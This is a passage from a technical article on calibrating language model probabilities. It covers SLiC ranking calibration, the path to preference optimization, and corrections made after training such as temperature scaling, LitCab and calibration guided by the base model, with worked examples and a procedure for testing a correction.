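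4. Continue training with a loss that ranks the candidates, plus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

The similarity score uses the model's own internal representations, which depend on the input and the surrounding words. The method compares spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. For each span in the candidate, it finds the most similar span in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision P. Doing the same from the reference to the candidate gives the recall R. The score is the sum over span lengths n:

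$$s(\hat y, \bar y; x) = \sum_{n} \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

For the ranking loss, the method draws random pairs of candidates and calls the one closer to the reference ŷ₊ and the other ŷ₋:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \delta - \log q(\hat y_+ \mid x) + \log q(\hat y_- \mid x)\bigr)$$

This loss depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, so a model could satisfy it by making both candidates very unlikely, as long as the worse one's probability fell further. The penalty discourages this by summing the KL divergence between the new and old next-token distributions over each position in the reference.

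Zhao and colleagues tested each ingredient on four summarization datasets with a 500-million-parameter model. The table gives the relative improvement in ROUGE over the fine-tuned model. Other settings differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Ingredient | Gain with each option |
|---|---|
| Similarity score | ROUGE 3.26%, internal representations 3.20%, plain token embeddings 1.64% |
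| Loss | Random pairs 4.27%, pairs with a margin that depends on similarity 3.63%, BRIO's list 3.49%, expected similarity 3.47% |
| Penalty | KL divergence 4.09%, cross-entropy 4.06%, none 3.48% |
| Source of candidates | Beam search 3.70%, top-p sampling 3.51%, diverse beam search 3.26% |
| Starting checkpoint | Lowest perplexity 4.93%, highest ROUGE 3.96% |

The simplest loss, which ignores how much closer one candidate is to the reference than the other, did best. Measuring closeness with the model's internal representations worked about as well as measuring it with ROUGE, even though ROUGE was also the evaluation metric, so the gains do not come only from training on that metric.

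SLiC also reduced some known faults of beam search. Fine-tuned models got worse when the beam considered too many candidates, whereas SLiC models kept improving. Without a correction for length, the fine-tuned model's ROUGE score fell by about 5%, but the SLiC model's score hardly changed. On summaries of Reddit posts, the share of outputs with repeated phrases fell from 0.90% to 0.12%. SLiC helped models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, though the gain varied by dataset. For the largest model, the ROUGE score for single words rose from 44.3 to 48.0 on one set of news summaries and from 49.6 to 49.8 on another.

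### Why a correct ranking is not calibration

SLiC calibrates only the order of the outputs, and its margin can make correct probabilities wrong. If it ranks the shop translations A, B, C, D with a margin of 1, the loss reaches zero only when each translation is at least e (about 2.7) times as likely as the next. The most even probabilities that satisfy this are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, with a collision ratio of 1.6. A model with the correct probabilities would have a positive loss on these pairs, and training would push it toward mode collapse. The penalty and a smaller margin reduce this effect but don't give the model any information about the correct frequencies.

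The ranking is also only as good as closeness to the reference is as a measure of quality. D has a different word order from the other three translations, so a score that compares words position by position ranks it above them only when the reference is D itself, which happens for one input in ten. Similarly, if the single reference summary of the bridge closure led with the closure, a good summary that led with the cost would rank below a mediocre one that led with the closure.

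### The line to preference optimization

The next step was to replace closeness to the reference with a direct judgement of quality. Researchers had already trained summarizers with reinforcement learning on human comparisons, and direct preference optimization (DPO) later removed the need for a separate reward model when learning from such comparisons. Like SLiC, DPO raises the log probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one and limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

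One descendant, the 2024 self-play method SPIN, needs no human comparisons because it treats the reference as the preferred output and the model's own output as the rejected one. Li and colleagues note that SPIN's designers proved that it converges to the data distribution. That would make it a route to distributional calibration, unlike SLiC, but the proof concerns the full target distribution. With one reference per input, SPIN is limited by the same shortage of data as cross-entropy, and it takes more compute because the model has to keep generating outputs during training.

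### Choosing a method

The third column below gives the probabilities of A, B, C and D that each loss would produce if applied word by word to unlimited random references.

| Method | Target it serves | Shop sentence at the optimum | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Human frequencies | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | The default, with few passes and many similar inputs |
| Label smoothing at 0.1 | Chance of being right, for short answers | 0.21, 0.16, 0.11, 0.05 | Multiple-choice or classification tasks, but not for sampling long text |
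| Smoothing known examples only | Chance of being right | Depends on which examples count as known | Question answering where the model already knows much of the material |
| GEM at β = 0.7 | Variety | 0.32, 0.31, 0.19, 0.18 | Repeated attempts, or further training that needs varied outputs |
| Focal loss at γ = 2 | Variety and rare patterns | 0.22, 0.30, 0.17, 0.31 | Rarely, if the probabilities themselves matter |
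| TOFU | Variety and rare patterns | Each choice flatter than with focal loss | Many attempts with an automatic check |
| SED-SFT with k = 2 | Variety at open positions | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | Maths training before reinforcement learning, after testing the settings |
| BRIO and SLiC | Order by closeness to the reference | No fixed values | One good summary or translation per input, chosen by beam search |

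## Correcting the probabilities after training

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still adjust its probabilities, and the right adjustment depends on what they are for. A developer who wants varied translations has to change the distribution from which the model samples, but one who wants to know when to trust an answer needs only a better confidence score, which leaves the model's text unchanged. If a model answers "Paris" in 95 runs out of 100, and answers given that consistently are right 75% of the time, the developer can fix the score by reporting 0.75 beside the answer, without making the model write "Lyon" more often. Most published methods correct the confidence score.

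### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling keeps the model's weights and fits a single number, τ, on examples that the model did not train on. The best temperature minimizes the average loss on those examples:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau>0}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log q_\tau(y_n \mid x_n), \qquad q_\tau(v \mid x) \propto q(v \mid x)^{1/\tau}$$

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 replaces them with their square roots, 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

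At the best temperature, the derivative of the loss with respect to 1/τ is zero. Writing z for the model's scores, this means that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_v q_{\tau}(v \mid x_n)\,z_{n,v} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} z_{n,y_n}.$$

The left side is the average score of tokens sampled from the model, and the right side is the average score of the reference tokens. Only these two averages have to match, so the fitted model can still be wrong on every input.

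Suppose each translation of the shop sentence is a single token and the model starts with the overcommitted probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The best temperature is 2.8, which changes them to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The total variation distance from the translators' distribution falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the collision ratio falls from 1.7 to 0.93. A now has the right probability, and the remaining error is among B, C and D. The model gave these three equal probabilities, so no temperature can separate them.

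### What one temperature cannot fix

Temperature never changes the order of the tokens. A model that ranks "shops" above "store" after "The" does so at every setting.

The long tail of bad tokens is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the overcommitted model keeps 99% of its probability on the four translations, in the same proportions, and spreads the other 1% evenly over 10,000 bad strings. At a temperature of 2.8, the bad strings would have 97% of the probability. The fitted temperature is therefore only 1.12, which leaves A with 0.63 and still almost quadruples the bad strings' share, to 3.9%. Cutting off the tail before applying the temperature would solve the problem here, but in a real model it works only where valid tokens rank above invalid ones.

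A single temperature also cannot correct errors in opposite directions. For example, on two-answer questions close to the training set, a model might give its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 when 0.7 would be right. On distant two-answer questions, it might give 0.6 when 0.8 would be right. With equal numbers of both, the best temperature is about 2, which changes 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.6 to 0.55. The average error falls from 0.20 to 0.15, but the error on distant questions grows from 0.20 to 0.25.

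Thousands of single references are plenty for fitting the temperature, which is only one number, if they are random draws that the model has not trained on. The original problem returns when the references come from the training set. For example, if a model has memorized output B and gives it a probability of 0.90, the reference is B every time, so the model looks underconfident and the fit pushes the temperature toward zero.

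Relying on a single reference can also distort the correction through the loss used to train it. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token and introduced a loss called selective smoothing. This loss uses cross-entropy where the model's top token matches the reference and pushes toward a uniform distribution where it does not. After "The", a model that prefers "shop" therefore counts as wrong whenever the translator wrote "store". With equal weight on the two parts, a model free to choose any probabilities would minimize this loss by giving "shop" its correct 2/3 and spreading the other 1/3 evenly over the whole vocabulary, much as label smoothing does with a smaller share. The confidence score for "shop" would be good, but the distribution would be useless for sampling. A temperature cannot go that far, because it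 preserves the order of the tokens, but the loss pushes it in that direction.

### Temperatures fitted for confidence in meanings

In *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) reported that a temperature can calibrate the summed probabilities of all wordings of an answer, even though it acts on individual tokens. In a fuller 2026 study, Lamb and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on three sets of questions. For each set, they fitted the temperature on about 60,000 questions, chose between versions of the fit on 2,000 more, and tested on another 2,000. They measured semantic calibration with ten answers per question.

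The table compares the error at the better of two common fixed temperatures, 0.5 and 1, with the error at the fitted temperature. The error is a version of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of answers. The fitted temperature is in brackets.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.070 to 0.049 (1.26) | 0.158 to 0.057 (2.00) | 0.042 to 0.049 (1.38) |
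| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.165 to 0.080 (1.80) | 0.319 to 0.155 (2.41) | 0.050 to 0.058 (1.75) |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.062 to 0.064 (1.18) | 0.087 to 0.055 (1.70) | 0.060 to 0.104 (1.09) |

Fitting the temperature helped most on Natural Questions, where the models were right less than half the time and badly overconfident. On SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer, the models were right about 95% of the time, and fitting made calibration worse for all three. This may be because a passage often allows several phrasings of the same answer. If a model assigns too much probability to the reference's phrasing, fitting raises the temperature, even when the model's confidence in the meaning is already about right. The fitted temperature still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen on SQuAD, it raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.73.

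The best temperature for the same Llama model was 1.26 on one set of trivia questions and 2.00 on another, so a temperature fitted on one task may not suit another.

More flexible corrections did worse than a single temperature. For Llama on Natural Questions, a separate temperature for each token gave an error of 0.149, and a separate scale and offset for each word in the vocabulary gave 0.168. Lamb and colleagues suggest that such methods fit frequent filler words instead of the words that carry the answer. The training settings may also explain the result, since both methods used a tenth of the single temperature's learning rate, and the second ended close to an unfitted model. Kumar and Sarawagi found in 2019 that varying the temperature worked better than a single value for the Transformer they studied.

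### LitCab

An earlier method could change the order of outputs as well as their spread. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, added one linear layer to Llama2-7B, an open model of the time, and left the rest of the model unchanged. At each position, the layer reads the model's last internal representation, h, and adds a correction to the score of every token:

$$z'_t = z_t + W h_t + b$$

The added weights amount to less than 2% of the model's own. Training compares a correct answer y, usually the reference, with the model's own incorrect answers y′, usually three per question:

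$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{y'} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + \hat p(y' \mid x) - \hat p(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here the confidence p̂ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1, so the loss reaches zero only when the right answer has a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer has 0. Because the loss is linear in each confidence, it favours confidences of 0 or 1 even where the evidence is mixed, so it is not a proper scoring rule. The small size of the layer probably keeps the result reasonable.

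Averaged over eight tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.137 to 0.093. About half of that reduction came from one task, questions with several answers, where ECE fell from 0.290 to 0.096. On the other seven tasks, average ECE fell from 0.115 to 0.093.

Temperature scaling did worse than no correction, with an average error of 0.145. Its largest failure was on biographies, where it raised the error from 0.169 to 0.246. That task had no references, so Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on correct claims that the model itself had written. A model gives high probability to text it has just generated, and leaving out the false claims removed the evidence of overconfidence, so the fit made the model even more confident.

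### Using the base model as a guide

Labelled answers are expensive in fields like medicine. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are often well calibrated on short answers, so a tuned model's base version can replace the labels. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on multiple-choice questions. They chose the temperature that minimized the KL divergence between the tuned model's probabilities for the options and the base model's.

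Fitting a temperature to match the tuned model's probabilities to the base model's goes wrong when the two models give their highest probability to different options. Suppose the tuned model gives A 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each, while the base model gives B 0.70 and the others 0.10 each. No temperature can make B the tuned model's most probable option. The closest match is at infinite temperature, where every option gets 0.25, even though A may well be correct. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models give the same option the highest probability, a method they call DACA.

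On MMLU, the method cut the expected calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%. A temperature fitted on labelled questions reached 9.7%, though with few labels per subject. The base version of a different model can also serve as the guide. With the base version of Gemma-3-12B as its guide, GPT-4o's error fell from 21.2% to 7.0% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. For a Llama model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, the method cut the error from 14.9% to 4.6%.

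Ignoring disagreements throws away a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, a separate team, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), found that the typical tuned model disagreed with its base version on 29% of the medical questions and 47% of a set of maths problems. They keep these questions but give each one a weight. To calculate it, they divide the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice by its probability for its own top choice, which gives 0.10/0.70, or 0.14, in the example above. They then multiply this by the average of the same ratio in a few other base models. Across 12 tuned models, the average ECE on the medical questions was 5.1%, compared with 6.7% for DACA. Every model improved, although a third of the average improvement came from one small model, Gemma-3-4B.

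*SupportCal* also derives the condition for a finite best temperature to exist. Across the whole weighted dataset, the tuned model's scores must have a higher average when weighted by the base model's probabilities than when weighted equally. In the example, the condition fails because A has by far the highest score, but the base model gives it a weight of only 0.10, compared with 0.25 under equal weighting. The 2025 paper's simpler rule, that the temperature goes to infinity whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability, is too strong. The base model might favour the tuned model's close second choice, which could still satisfy the condition.

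These methods need a fixed list of options, or a yes-or-no question about whether an answer is right. For free-form answers, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the tuned model write the answer, runs the same text through the base model, and uses the average of the base model's token probabilities as the confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this lowered ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA and from 0.453 to 0.246 on Natural Questions. A temperature fitted on labelled answers lowered it further, to 0.023 and 0.046. It beat BaseCal in 11 of the 12 free-form comparisons, so it is the better choice when labels are available.

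For reasoning models, however, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine models and found that confidence taken from base models was poorly calibrated. Their alternative needs neither labels nor a base model. They draw two responses to each of 400 questions and record whether the final answers agree. They then fit a rising step function that predicts the rate of agreement from the first response's score, such as its average token probability. If answers that scored about 0.9 match the second answer 70% of the time, a new answer with that score gets a confidence of 0.70. Once the function is fitted, the method needs only one response per question.

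Zollo and colleagues report much better calibration across five tasks. The method fits probabilities to agreement among the model's answers rather than to their correctness, so, like semantic entropy, it misses errors the model makes consistently.

### Changing what the model writes

A corrected score leaves the range of outputs as narrow as before. Besides temperature, the main way to widen it without retraining is to combine the tuned model with the model it came from, an approach that Banayeeanzade and colleagues list among existing ways to improve diversity. In its simplest form, one multiplies powers of the two distributions and rescales:

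$$q_w(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-w}\,\pi(y)^{w}$$

Here π is the tuned model, π_ref is the model before tuning, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If reward-based training with reward R and penalty strength β has reached its optimum, π is proportional to π_ref multiplied by e^(R/β), so the combination q_w is proportional to π_ref multiplied by e^(wR/β). Training with a penalty 1/w times as strong would have produced the same distribution.

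In the earlier example, a slightly higher reward and a weak penalty gave translation D a probability of 0.9996. Setting w to 0.1 gives the four translations probabilities of 0.34, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.23, and the first three keep the translators' proportions. Raising the tuned model's temperature to 10 instead gives 0.19, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.45, which also lowers D's probability but makes the first three nearly equal.

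The result is exact only for whole outputs. In practice it would have to be applied token by token, which makes it an approximation. Applying it also requires running both models and brings back some of the bad outputs that tuning had removed.

When the options form a short list, a program can prompt the model for the probability of each one and then choose among them with a random-number generator, instead of relying on the model's own sampling. This would have worked for GPT-4o, which could describe the 70/30 split that it failed to sample from.

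### Fitting and testing a correction

The following procedure works for both kinds of correction:

1. **Choose the target.** For sampling, use how often people produce each output. For a confidence score, use how often answers are right, and decide in advance who judges them.
2. **Collect several new human outputs per input.** Include inputs from the training set or close to it, and inputs on topics that the training set does not cover. For a confidence score, also collect judgements of the model's answers.
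3. **Split by input.** All outputs for one input belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test repeats inputs that the fit has already used.
4. **Fit the simplest correction first.** A few hundred inputs can be enough for one temperature, while a method with thousands of parameters can memorize a small set of references just as the original model did.
5. **Test near and distant inputs separately,** before and after the correction.

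A correction to the sampling distribution succeeds if, in both groups, the loss on held-out human outputs falls, the collision ratio moves closer to 1, and readers reject no more outputs than before. The reader check is needed because gibberish also lowers the collision ratio. A correction to a confidence score succeeds if the calibration error falls in both groups and AUROC does not. Accuracy doesn't help in judging a temperature on multiple-choice questions, because changing the temperature doesn't change the model's choice.

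Testing the two groups separately matters most when one of them is small. In the earlier example with two-answer questions, suppose nine out of ten test questions are close to the training set. The best temperature rises to 2.5, and the average error falls from 0.20 to 0.03, even though the error on the distant questions rises from 0.20 to 0.26. If a program can tell the groups apart in use, for instance by measuring each question's distance to the most similar training input, it can apply a different temperature to each group. If it can't, the uncorrected model is safer for distant questions, and the decision to deploy the correction should not be based on the overall average.
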